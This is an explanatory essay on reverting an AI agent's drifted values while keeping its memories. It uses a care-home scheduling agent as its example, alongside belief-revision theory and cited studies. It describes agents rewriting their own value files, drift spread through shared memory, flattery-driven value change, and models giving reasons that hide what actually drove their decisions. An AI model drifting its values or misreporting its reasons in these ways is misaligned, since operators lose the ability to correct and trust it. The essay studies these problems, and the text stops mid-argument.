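# Selectively Reverting an AI's Values While Keeping the Experiences That Changed Them

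## What is reverted and what is kept?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a calendar or a database. Many agents now keep a memory between sessions, so what they encounter in one session can affect what they do in later ones. Such an agent can come to rank, pursue or refuse different things than it did at release. A value shift is a lasting change of this kind, measured from a chosen reference point.

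Selective reversion means restoring an agent's earlier values while keeping its memories and evidence. A developer or operator may want to undo a value shift this way because the agent's months of experience with particular people can be valuable. But those experiences may have caused the shift, and the restored agent still has them. Whether such an agent is incoherent, and whether its values will drift again, depends largely on what the operator restores and keeps.

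### A scheduling agent in a care home

Suppose a care home uses an agent to schedule nurses' visits, meals and therapy. At first the agent ranks punctuality above residents' wishes and turns down any request that would delay the round. Over some months it logs 40 cases in which overriding a wish led to distress or injury. In one case, a resident asked to keep her early visit, the agent moved it to close a gap in the round, and she fell while getting up alone. After the fortieth case, the agent puts wishes first, even when this delays the schedule. The operator, who is responsible for staff hours and late medicines, restores the old ranking and keeps the logs. This is the injury version of the example.

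In the flattery version, the agent adopts the same new ranking without any accidents. One family wants their mother's day arranged to suit them. They praise the agent when it gives way and accuse it of cruelty when it doesn't, and eventually it puts wishes first for every resident. The operator again restores the old ranking and keeps the logs, which now contain the family's messages instead of records of falls. Someone who saw only the schedules could not tell the two agents apart.

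### Where an agent keeps its values and its experiences

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides what shapes an agent's behaviour into five layers. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, sets most of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses certain requests and favours certain priorities. The next two layers are usually plain text. One is the self-description file, which describes the agent's character and priorities and is loaded into every session, and the other is the memory store. The fifth layer is any change to the weights caused by the agent's own activity after release.

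OpenClaw, a framework for running persistent agents, stores the text layers as ordinary files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md for rules and priorities. The framework loads both at the start of every session. It keeps dated daily logs and a curated long-term memory, MEMORY.md, in separate files. In the care home, the old ranking might be a single line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to keep the round on time and grant requests when the schedule allows.

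The agent may be free to rewrite such a line. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with a statement that the file is the agent's to evolve, and with instructions to update it as the agent learns who it is and to tell the user about any change. Experience can therefore change the stated character in a few steps: the agent logs a case, draws a conclusion and edits the file.

Still, a line in a file affects the agent only through the model that reads it. The agent presumably cares about 40 accidents because its training gave it some concern for people's safety, and no edit to AGENTS.md removes that concern. The memory store also affects how the model interprets the line. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes soul.py, a system that keeps an agent's personality and values in an identity file, separate from a chronological memory log. Menon models the components as partly independent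 but concedes that this is an idealisation, because the memory file's contents shape how the agent interprets the identity file.

Tallam gives each layer rough marks from 0 to 1 for how well people can observe it (*o*) and how well they can reverse a change in it (*r*). The self-description file gets 1.00 and 0.95, memory 0.55 and 0.35, later weight changes 0.15 and 0.10. Tallam combines these marks with the rate at which a layer changes (*μ*) and the strength of its effect on what lies downstream (*c*) to give a "governance load":

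*g* = *μ* · *c* · (1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

The self-description file scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and later weight changes 0.90. These scores are illustrative guesses and the decimals mean little, but the ordering seems plausible. That ordering is awkward for selective reversion because the layer an operator can restore most easily accounts for the least of the difficulty.

Many deployed agents have no later weight changes. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually freeze the weights before release and update them in separate, controlled rounds, and a chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up in text. A system that keeps learning in its weights is harder to correct, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a text store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove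 a harmful pattern from the weights.

Researchers are starting to move memory into model weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports training a user's memory into a model's weights. This memory handled recent material well, but it lost facts as they aged and failed to detect when a fact had never been stored. Other designs, surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), confine new learning to a small add-on module, which at least contains a bad update. An operator could discard the module, but would then lose what the agent had learned along with the preferences it had developed. The remaining way to reverse those preferences is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. How long such a reversal lasts is a separate question.

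### What counts as a value

A "value" here means a stable pattern in what a system prioritizes, pursues and refuses. The care-home agent's values have shifted if it sides with the resident across many conflicts and many phrasings of the request, looks for ways to meet wishes that nobody has pressed, and objects when a manager tells it to override a resident's wish. Granting one late breakfast is not enough. Whether a shift is found also depends on the baseline, so an operator who compares the agent with how it was on the day of release may find a shift where one who compares it with last month finds none.

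This usage leaves open whether the agent is conscious, or whether anything matters to it as things matter to people. Philosophers disagree about how much mental life such terms require. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the viable versions of dispositionalism and interpretationism imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Dispositionalist theories identify these states by what a system is disposed to do. Under interpretationist theories, whether a system has them depends on whether attributing them explains the system better than treating it as a mere physical object or artifact would, a condition meant to exclude thermometers. If AI systems feel nothing, a theory that ties desire to felt pleasure implies that they have no desires.

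The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the more cautious terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Readers who prefer those terms can substitute them throughout, since an operator who wants the medicines delivered on time faces the same problem either way.

### Records, verdicts and absorbed lessons

An agent's past experiences can be kept in forms that carry very different amounts of the new value. A raw record reports events, such as that the agent moved the visit and the resident fell. A stored verdict evaluates them, such as that moving the visit was wrong. A lesson can also be absorbed into the weights, where training has made the model more willing to grant requests but left no entry that anyone could read or delete. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction within stored memory, between case-based memory,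 which retains what happened, and strategy-based memory, which extracts how to act.

Agent software routinely turns records into verdicts. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a background process, "dreaming", which is on by default and distils material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. In a separate file about the user, the guidance is to write preferences as current, undated commands and to replace a command when the preference changes. The history should stay in the daily notes. If the agent wrote "residents' wishes come first" in a file like this, the line would look much like an instruction from the operator and would not mention the falls or the family.

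Ding and colleagues distinguish facts, which an agent reasons over as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. They propose that every stored item carry eight fields, including its content, its scope, the chain of sources behind it, and a type (evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment). The care-home operator could then keep everything marked as evidence and review everything marked as preference or policy. But they report that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. With such a system, the operator would have to read the entries and sort them by hand, and many would mix facts with preferences ("moved Mrs K's visit again, bad idea, she fell").

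A verdict can also be a poor summary of the records behind it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any memory. The model wrote lessons from those same puzzles, updating the lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution available. Its accuracy then fell to little more than half. When it instead wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage, not the experiences. One cause Zhang and colleagues identify is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies.

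Puzzles are very different from values, so the result does not show that an agent's moral conclusions decay at the same rate. But it does make it easy to picture an agent drawing a conclusion that is too broad for its evidence. If most of the 40 cases involved frail residents and rescheduled morning visits, they don't support applying "wishes come first" to the resident who would like his tablets after the football. An operator who kept that verdict but discarded the records could no longer find the mistake.

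Raw records are selective too, because somebody or something chose what to write down. Tallam points out that a change in an agent's self-description alters what it notices, and so what it stores. The value shift may therefore have helped select the evidence that is kept. By the thirtieth accident, the agent may be logging every sign of distress but few of the overridden wishes that did no harm. In the flattery version, the log may hold hundreds of messages from one family and none from the residents whose visits ran late because of that family.

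In the care-home example, "the logs" will mean only the raw records. An operator who also keeps the verdicts as part of the agent's memory keeps part of the value shift. If the agent has absorbed the lesson into its weights, restoring every text file may revert little of that shift.

### The operator's four options

Selective reversion is one of four ways the operator can respond to the shift. The table gives the intended result of each. The result for full rollback applies if the operator has a saved state from before the first of the 40 cases.

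| Option | Values | Memories and evidence | The care-home agent afterwards (injury version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Changed values stay | Stay | Puts wishes first and has the 40 cases on file |
| Selective reversion | Earlier values return | Stay | Puts the schedule first and has the 40 cases on file |
| Full rollback | Earlier values return | Return to the earlier saved state | Puts the schedule first and has no record of the cases |
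| Memory deletion | Changed values stay | Go | Puts wishes first and has no record of why |

An operator can accidentally delete an agent's memories of certain experiences while keeping the values those experiences changed. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* documents a command that removes the memory entries it can trace to chosen sessions. The command leaves the original transcripts in place, and it misses untracked paraphrases and many of the edits that the agent made freely to its own files. If the care-home agent had rewritten its priorities in AGENTS.md after the accidents, forgetting those sessions could remove the accidents from its working memory but leave the new priorities in place. The command also removes an entire tracked entry if any part of it came from a chosen session, so if a note recorded both a fall and a resident's allergy, the command would remove the allergy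 information too.

Little research addresses undoing changes. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any kind of rollback. Tools do exist for the text layers. ClawSouls makes a command-line tool that can restore an agent's identity files from a checkpoint while keeping its memory, restore a single file, or restore everything. OpenClaw recommends keeping the whole workspace in Git, which stores successive versions of files, so an operator can restore last month's AGENTS.md without changing anything else.

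These tools restore only text. Whether the old ranking returns with it depends on the other layers. In a small experiment by Tallam, much of the changed behaviour persisted after the self-description file was restored. OpenClaw also loads MEMORY.md at the start of a private session. If the verdicts are still in that file, the care-home agent begins its first day after the reversion with a self-description that puts the schedule first and a memory file that describes moving the visit as wrong.

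## Did the experiences justify the new values or only cause them?

A reverted agent that again puts the schedule first while its files describe 40 harmful cases looks inconsistent if those cases gave it a reason to change its ranking, because that reason is still on file. In the flattery version, a family's praise and accusations changed the ranking without giving the agent much reason to change it, so the restored agent may have nothing on file that counts against the old ranking. The operator therefore cannot judge whether the agent is coherent without knowing which kind of value shift took place.

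### Derived and fundamental values

Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, distinguish derived values from fundamental ones. An agent has a derived value because of its beliefs about what serves something else it cares about. A fundamental value does not serve another value in this way. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate derived values with a choice between two lottery tickets. The person choosing is indifferent until she learns that the left ticket has won. She then prefers that ticket, but her desire to win has not changed.

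Information can also change a fundamental preference. In another of their examples, an outgoing person loses all taste for social events after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. The letter caused the change but didn't justify it, because nothing in it shows that social events are worse than she thought.

A shift in an agent's values after it read something informative doesn't show that the information justified the shift. The 40 cases could justify the new values, like the lottery result, if the agent already cared about people getting hurt and learned from the cases that overriding people's wishes gets them hurt. The cases could also merely cause the change, like the letter, and leave the agent so averse to refusing anyone anything that it would give in even to the resident who wants his tablets after the football.

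### Three models of preference change

The philosopher Richard Bradley compares three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). They differ in what they hold fixed.

In the classical model, only the agent's information changes. When it learns that *A* is true, it replaces each old degree of belief *P* with the probability it had assigned on the supposition of *A*:

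*Q*(·) = *P*(· | *A*)

The agent's preferences over actions then follow from its new beliefs. In the care home, the agent starts out wanting residents to be safe and believing that doing its rounds on time is the best way to achieve this. The 40 cases change its estimate of what happens when it overrides a resident's wishes, so it starts putting those wishes first, while its fundamental desires stay the same.

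The second model, Jeffrey conditioning, lets the agent's prior beliefs change too. Suppose the agent has had all 40 cases on file for weeks and has put the falls down to old age. On rereading them it comes to think that disrupted routines cause falls. No new fact has arrived, but the agent now gives one hypothesis more weight than its rival. If *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on are the rival hypotheses, its new degree of belief in any statement *β*, such as "she will fall if I move her visit", is

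*Q*(*β*) = Σ *P*(*β* | *αᵢ*) · *Q*(*αᵢ*)

Here the agent keeps its view of what would follow from each hypothesis and changes only how likely it thinks each one is. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley argues that those conditional beliefs can also change, and that such a change need not result from learning a fact. In both cases, the agent still wants what it wanted at release.

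Generalised conditioning, the third model, allows fundamental desires to change. With *V* for the old desirability of a statement's being true and *W* for the new one, the rule is

*W*(*β*) = Σ [*V*(*β* | *αᵢ*) + *W*(*αᵢ*)] · *Q*(*αᵢ* | *β*)

The new desirability of *β* is an average over the ways *β* could come true, with more weight on the likelier ones. The term *W*(*αᵢ*) is important because the agent can revise it without revising any belief. In the flattery version, the family's messages might make it more desirable to the agent to give way, while its beliefs about falls, medicines and staff hours stay the same.

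The first two models share a condition that an operator could try to check. If *ω* and *ω′* are completely described outcomes, *v* is desirability before the change and *v*\* is desirability after it, then

*v*\*(*ω*) ≥ *v*\*(*ω′*) if and only if *v*(*ω*) ≥ *v*(*ω′*)

In other words, the agent ranks complete outcomes exactly as before. To test this, the operator could describe two days on which nobody gets hurt or upset and every medicine arrives on time. On the first, the round runs exactly on schedule, but a resident doesn't get the early visit she asked for. On the second, she gets the visit and the round finishes late. An agent that changed its ranking only because of the accidents should compare these days as it did at release, while one that the family has won over might now prefer the second.

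The results of this check would be hard to interpret. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that real agents have preferences over complete outcomes, and think it plausible that describing options in more detail can itself change what someone prefers. A language model's answer may also depend on the wording, so the operator would need to phrase each question in many ways and put the same questions to a copy running on the release-day files.

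A fundamental change can still have grounds, which are considerations that the value rests on and that the agent could cite for it. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley treats preference change as something an agent can reach by judgement, not only as the mechanical result of existing desires and new information. The care-home agent might reconsider how much a resident's control over her own morning matters and conclude that it had given this too little weight. The operator therefore needs to know whether a fundamental value changed and, separately, whether there were grounds for the change.

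### When different things start to matter

Bradley's models specify how an agent's other attitudes should adjust after an initial change, but they don't explain what produced that change. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, makes the related complaint that the Bayesian model neglects an important mechanism of change.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer an account of the source. At any time only some properties of the options motivate an agent, and they call the set of these properties *M*. A stable "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. The agent weakly prefers *x* to *y* exactly when the motivating properties of *x* rank at least as high as those of *y*:

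*x* ≽ *y* in state *M* if and only if {*P* in *M* : *x* has *P*} ≥ {*P* in *M* : *y* has *P*}

One example is a person who, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food for how healthy it is and no longer cares whether it tastes rich.

Suppose the care-home agent's weighing relation ranks "the resident wants it" above "it is punctual", and ranks either property above having neither. While only punctuality motivates the agent, it keeps to its round rather than grant a request that would delay the round, because granting the request has no property that motivates the agent. Once residents' wishes also motivate it, it grants the request. Its weighing relation has not changed, and it may have known all along what each resident wanted.

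In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Dietrich and List argue that learning alone doesn't satisfactorily explain many such changes. For example, a businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, or someone with racist preferences gives them up after bonding with a new neighbour. Properties can also stop motivating people. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring about poverty while still knowing everything he knew about it. This resembles what the operator is attempting, since the agent would keep the 40 cases on file but they would no longer affect its ranking. If Dietrich and List are right, people quite easily stop being moved by things they still know about, though that doesn't make it reasonable.

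They also distinguish the properties that motivate an agent from those that ought to, by whatever normative standard one adopts. By most standards, a resident's risk of falling ought to affect when the nurse visits, but the loudness of the resident's family ought not to. A shift without new information can therefore happen for good or bad reasons, although a follower of David Hume would deny that reason can assess fundamental desires.

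Strohmaier and Messerli object that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference. If so, it is the fundamental preference, and a change in what motivates the agent changes only derived preferences. They also see no reason why the weighing relation should stay fixed for life. Someone who always counted mathematics against a university course can become an enthusiastic student of mathematics, which a fixed weighing relation can't explain.

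### Do fundamental values change at all?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's fundamental tastes don't change. Strohmaier and Messerli's survey describes how they explained away two apparent counterexamples. On their account, heroin users have a constant desire for "euphoria", and each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce, so they take more. People who give up shoulder pads haven't changed their taste either, because they wanted social distinction from their clothes and shoulder pads stopped providing it. If every apparent value shift worked like this, an AI's fundamental values would never drift, and an operator would only be dealing with changed beliefs or circumstances.

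Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a stable-preference model isn't right just because it can be constructed. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, which also realises a person's preferences, so there is a known causal path from the drug to a fundamental change in preferences. The hidden desires and extra assumptions can also be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Dietrich and List object on formal grounds that if all preference change is learning, the agent must have given some probability in advance to every outcome that later matters to it, so it can never have been unaware of any of them.

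One may also doubt that any preference is fundamental. Bradley points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, and that wealth loses its appeal if others will kill for it. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that new information can disturb any preference. By "fundamental" they mean only that a preference is not based on another preference. If every preference were based on another, the chain would be endless or circular. A finite mind cannot store an endless chain, and circular justification looks like a fallacy.

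For AI systems, the case for fundamental change seems stronger where training continues, because training alters the weights directly, whether or not the system has any reason to favour the result. Stigler and Becker's view looks more attractive for an agent with frozen weights, because the same network is processing different files and one could describe it as having fixed values and new inputs. But the weights also determine how the agent responds to praise, so this description fits the flattery version just as well, and frozen weights don't show that a shift had grounds.

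### How an AI's values can move without reasons

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* identifies three ways the goals of an agent that keeps learning after release could change. It is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues.

The first is uncontrolled generalisation. A developer can choose training material with the model's values in mind, but an agent that learns on the job is in effect trained to do well at the job. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. If the care home rewarded its agent for family satisfaction, the agent would tend to learn to give way to families whether or not this helped the residents. The reward would change the agent's values without giving it any reason to think the new ones are better.

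Reflective goal revision is more likely to involve reasons. An agent may revise its goals because it notices that two of them conflict, or because it faces a situation that no instructions cover. It may also come to see several values as instances of a simpler one. The care-home agent might decide that privacy and the choice of meals and visiting times all matter because residents should control their own day, and then rank punctuality lower. According to the post, several researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way. The post also says that the same process can lead to a wider circle of moral concern or to an extreme view that almost everyone would find atrocious, so having reasons doesn't guarantee a good result.

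The third pathway is spread through shared memory. An agent in another care home might read "residents' wishes come first" in a common store without seeing any of the cases. The entry could still give the agent a reason to hold the value, as a trusted colleague's advice would, but the agent would need some basis for trusting it. The post also cites Alex Mallen's argument that values which favour gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they motivate an agent to pass them on. If he is right, a value's popularity among agents is poor evidence of its merit.

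Repetition alone can have a similar effect within one agent. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can grow stronger each time an agent rewrites its summary of it. "Likes an early visit" might become "insists on an early visit" and then "never move her visit", although the resident has said nothing new. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that in simulated stock trading, recent models generally resisted pressure to abandon their assigned goal, but many still drifted when they continued from the record of a run that had pursued a different goal. An earlier agent's behavior is seldom a good reason for an agent to abandon its own instructions.

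These influences can build on one another. Subramani and colleagues describe an agent that picks up an undesirable tendency through poor generalisation, refines it into a coherent goal through reflection and then spreads it to others. In the flattery version, the agent might first learn to give way to one family and only later settle on residents' autonomy as its reason. By the time the operator looks, the agent has a respectable defence of the value that played no part in how it acquired it. The value's current basis matters more than its origin for the coherence question, but the origin still matters to an operator deciding how far to trust the agent's judgement.

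### Telling reasons from causes

An operator can test what an agent's values depend on by copying the agent and changing what each copy reads, which nobody can do with a person.

One test is to convince one copy of the AI that somebody made the reports up. If its new ranking rests on them, the ranking should weaken. If it doesn't weaken, the reports may only have caused the shift, but the value may also have other support. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy both for its own sake and because she thinks it reduces corruption. She would still prefer it if she turned out to be wrong about corruption. Asking whether the shift would have occurred had the reports been false proves little, because an agent that believed 40 invented reports would reasonably change its ranking too.

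In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Grok 4's stated political beliefs shifted by 27.2% after it read long texts. To test whether relevant information caused the shifts, they masked the sentences in six texts that were closest in meaning to each of ten political topics. With conservative texts, Grok 4's shift rate was 90% both before masking and with the 200 closest sentences masked. With progressive texts, it varied between 53% and 83% under masking, with no steady trend. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the texts drives the shifts more than specific relevant information does.

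That conclusion seems too strong. When Grok 4 read only the 50 closest sentences from the conservative texts, the shift rate was again 90%. Apparently, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough to cause the shift, as with the citizen who has two supports for one preference. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that their method measures similarity of meaning, not deeper relevance. For example, a chapter on the limits of government may bear on gun control without mentioning guns. The experiment does show that a shift may remain after the obvious evidence is removed, so an operator may not be able to undo one by editing a few log entries.

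A second test is whether the shift in values tracks the strength of the evidence. Forty separate falls should change the agent's values more than one fall logged 40 times. Adding cases in which the agent overrode a wish and nobody came to harm should partly reverse the shift. In the flattery version, if a tenth message from the same family changes the agent's values as much as the first did, the agent is probably not responding to the messages as evidence.

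Current models give mixed results on this test. Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another on moral dilemmas and safety questions, using a different technique each time. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted at a rate of 72.7% when the persuader offered relevant information and 64.4% when it cited the support of high-status people. The corresponding rates were 37.8% and 42.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, and 24.4% for both techniques for GPT-OSS-120B. An endorsement can be some evidence for a view, so these figures don't prove that the models were irrational. But they do mean we can't safely infer that an agent had strong grounds for changing its beliefs just because the change was large.

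The shift should also stay within the area the evidence covers. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memories and gave the agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the stored preferences degraded the agents' tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. In the care home, a note that one manager dislikes long meetings might lead the agent to book shorter therapy sessions, even though the note is no reason to shorten them.

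The third test is whether the agent can cite evidence for its new ranking. If it can't, the ranking has no grounds in the sense used here. But the evidence an agent cites may have nothing to do with what changed its ranking. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for factors that significantly changed models' decisions but that the models never gave as justification in their written reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and the factors they found included writing formality, Spanish fluency, gender and race. The flattered agent could likewise cite residents' dignity and not mention the family.

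Keeping the memories makes this problem worse in one way, because an agent that remembers 40 accidents can always cite them when asked for its reasons. Subramani and colleagues hope that detailed memory will improve agents' accounts of themselves, assuming the agents are honest. That seems right for questions about what an agent did, but a log of events does not record which of them changed the agent's ranking, or how. The operator can test the agent's stated reason by varying the copies so that it no longer holds and checking whether the ranking changes.

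### When only derived values have moved

Suppose the tests give clear results in the injury version. The new ranking weakens in a copy that believes the reports were false, it depends on the number and seriousness of the cases, and the agent still compares harmless days as it did at release. The agent originally ranked punctuality first because it believed that a punctual round kept residents safe. The cases changed that belief, and with it the ranking, but not the agent's fundamental values, so there is nothing to revert at that level.

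The agent still has its original concern for residents' safety, and that concern led it from the 40 cases to the new ranking. An operator would therefore be wrong to describe the reversion as giving the agent its original values back. If the operator only restores the old line in AGENTS.md, the agent can soon reason its way to the new ranking again. The operator would also have to change a belief or value that had not drifted, so that the old ranking fits with the rest of what the agent believes and wants.

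## What else must change if the value goes and the evidence stays?

In the injury version, let *E* stand for the 40 logged cases and *V* for the new ranking, which puts residents' wishes before the schedule. The agent gets from *E* to *V* by a bridge principle, an assumption that links a body of evidence to an evaluation. The simplest such principle is "if *E*, then *V*". An agent that accepts both *E* and this principle can derive *V* again in one step each time an operator deletes it, so the agent has to lose the bridge principle too if it is to keep *E* without *V*.

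### Contracting a set of beliefs

Logicians call the removal of a belief "contraction". Their dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), an agent contracting by *V* should end up with a set of sentences that no longer implies *V*, and should give up as little else as possible. Deleting *V* is not enough if the other sentences still imply it.

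Some models of contraction work on a "belief base", which contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently of others. The agent drops beliefs that follow from the base when they lose their support. A *V*-kernel is a set of sentences in the base that implies *V* and has no smaller subset that does. A contraction by *V* has to remove at least one sentence from every *V*-kernel. If the care-home agent's base contains just the logs (*E*) and the bridge (*E* → *V*), these two form the only kernel, so the contraction must remove at least one of them.

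Suppose the agent has also written *V* into AGENTS.md and holds it in its own right. The base is then {*V*, *E*, *E* → *V*}, with two kernels, {*V*} and {*E*, *E* → *V*}. Restoring the old file removes the first kernel but leaves the second. Suppose an agent in another home copied *V* from a shared store without seeing any cases. It has only the first kernel, so restoring its file would be enough to remove *V*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two bases can represent the same beliefs and still respond differently to the same change.

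Removing the bridge principle is also the only efficient way to remove the value. Suppose the agent has 40 cases and holds the principle that any 30 such cases justify the new ranking. Each set of 30 then forms a kernel together with the principle. An operator would have to delete 11 cases to break every kernel by removing evidence, whereas removing the principle alone breaks them all.

AGM doesn't determine which belief to give up. Gärdenfors proposed that agents give up the least "entrenched" beliefs, roughly those least useful in inquiry and deliberation. On this view, an agent should generally give up a single factual statement before a law of nature, because the law explains more. The bridge principle is more like a law than a log entry, so giving up the principle and keeping the records seems to reverse the usual order. But 40 dated records of injuries are hard to disbelieve, and an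 agent could reasonably be surer of them than of any principle about what they justify. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory requires such an ordering but gives limited guidance on how to obtain one, so in the care home the operator would in effect be choosing it.

### A system that records its reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", a program that records why it holds each item and uses the records to update the rest. The items can represent desires and rules as well as beliefs, so the system suits values better than a theory that deals only in beliefs. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) sets out its essentials. Each reason has the form (*I*, *O*, *c*): the system must hold the conclusion *c* if it holds everything in the list *I* and nothing in the list *O*. With *B* for the bridge principle,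 the care-home agent's reason is

({*E*, *B*}, { }, *V*)

A state of the system is legal only if it contains every conclusion whose reason is satisfied and a noncircular argument supports each item in it. If an operator deletes *V* but leaves *E*, *B* and the reason in place, the state is not legal, and the next update restores *V*. Contraction in this system therefore means removing all the reasons for an item.

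The list *O* allows a gentler method that deletes nothing. Suppose the agent's reason is ({*E*}, {*U*}, *V*), where *U* is the claim that these cases don't support the new ranking. If the agent comes to accept *U*, it drops *V* and keeps *E*. *U* would be an undercutting reason, which is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. The operator would still need some grounds for *U*.

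The operator could add "the schedule comes first" as a premise and tell the system that this contradicts *V*. A companion procedure then looks for an assumption to defeat, but never removes premises or reasons. If the agent held the bridge principle only as an assumption, the procedure may give it up. If the whole argument for *V* runs from premises by steps that allow no exceptions, the procedure finds nothing to defeat and leaves the contradiction in place. The care-home agent is in much the same position once the operator has restored its old file.

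Finding every argument for *V* may also be impractical. Almeida and Casals report that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so large systems often need approximations that may lose the theory's guarantees. After months of work, a real agent may have reached *V* through several arguments, and an operator who removes the obvious one can't be sure that no others remain.

### Other conclusions that used the same bridge

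"If *E*, then *V*" is probably a special case of a broader rule, such as "if a practice keeps injuring residents, preventing those injuries comes before punctuality". The agent may have applied the broader rule to other parts of its logs. After two residents slipped in a wet corridor, it started the round later on cleaning days. After a choking incident, it gave slow eaters another ten minutes at lunch. Both changes reduced punctuality, and the operator was happy with them.

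If the operator removes the broad principle, these conclusions lose their support too. An agent that held them only because they followed from the principle would drop them, and the round would start on time even when the floors were wet. An operator who meant to change one ranking would have made the agent worse at responding to injuries in general.

A narrower change would preserve the agent's judgments about floors and lunches. The operator could add an exception so that injuries no longer count against a practice if they followed an overridden wish. The agent would then treat a fall on a wet floor as a reason to change the schedule, but not an identical fall after a moved visit, and it could cite nothing to explain the difference. AGM permits such an exception because it requires only consistency and small losses, but the agent did not have this exception at release.

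### Four ways to restore the old conduct

Evidence usually makes an agent more or less confident, and does not settle a matter outright. Let *H* be the hypothesis that overriding residents' wishes does serious harm, and suppose that at release the agent gives it a probability of 0.2. The likelihood ratio of some evidence is the number of times likelier that evidence is if *H* is true than if *H* is false. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on *H* by this ratio. If the 40 cases are independent and have a combined ratio of 16, then

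(0.2 / 0.8) × 16 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.8. No single case needs to be striking. If all 40 carry equal weight, each has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07, which is plausible in a building where frail people sometimes fall under any schedule.

Suppose also that overriding a wish gains 1 unit of value by keeping the round on time, but loses 3 units if *H* is true. The expected value of overriding is then 1 − 3*P*(*H*), which is positive only when *P*(*H*) is below 1/3. The agent therefore overrides wishes at release and stops after the 40 cases. The table shows what happens when an operator tries to restore the old behavior by changing one number at a time and the agent then reasons from its logs.

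| Agent | Prior for *H* | Likelihood ratio of the logs | Weight on harm | *P*(*H*) | Value of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release, before any cases | 0.2 | none yet | 3 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| After the 40 cases | 0.2 | 16 | 3 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| (a) *H* reset to 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 3 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| (b) Lower prior | 1/65 | 16 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| (c) Logs made uninformative | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
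| (d) Lower weight on harm | 0.2 | 16 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.04 |

Resetting *H* to 0.2 fails as soon as the agent reasons from the logs, because the same prior and the same evidence give 0.8 again. If the operator instead means 0.2 to be the agent's opinion with the logs already taken into account, the agent must have started with odds of 1 to 64, since the evidence is 16 times as likely if *H* is true as if it is false. Option (a) then becomes option (b).

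With a prior of 1/65, the agent gives all 40 cases their full weight and arrives at the opinion it had at release. Any prior under 1/33 would be low enough to make it override again. But this agent has to start out almost certain that overriding doesn't do serious harm, whereas the original thought there was a one-in-five chance that it did. This difference affects the agent's other judgments that rely on *H*. If asked whether a new nurse needs a warning about moving visits, it would be no more concerned after 40 injuries than the original was before the first. Further cases could still bring the shift back.

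Option (c) makes the agent unable to learn from the cases. With a likelihood ratio of 1, it treats 40 injuries as equally likely whether overriding is harmful or harmless, so 400 more would still leave it at 0.2. A less extreme change would also work, since any combined ratio below 2 keeps *P*(*H*) under 1/3. But on the logarithmic scale, where evidence is additive, this still cuts the weight of each case to less than a quarter of what it was. Such a cut would be right if the original ratio was too high, for instance because the agent logged the injuries and skipped the uneventful mornings. If the evidence has no such fault, the operator has made the agent worse at judging it than it was at release.

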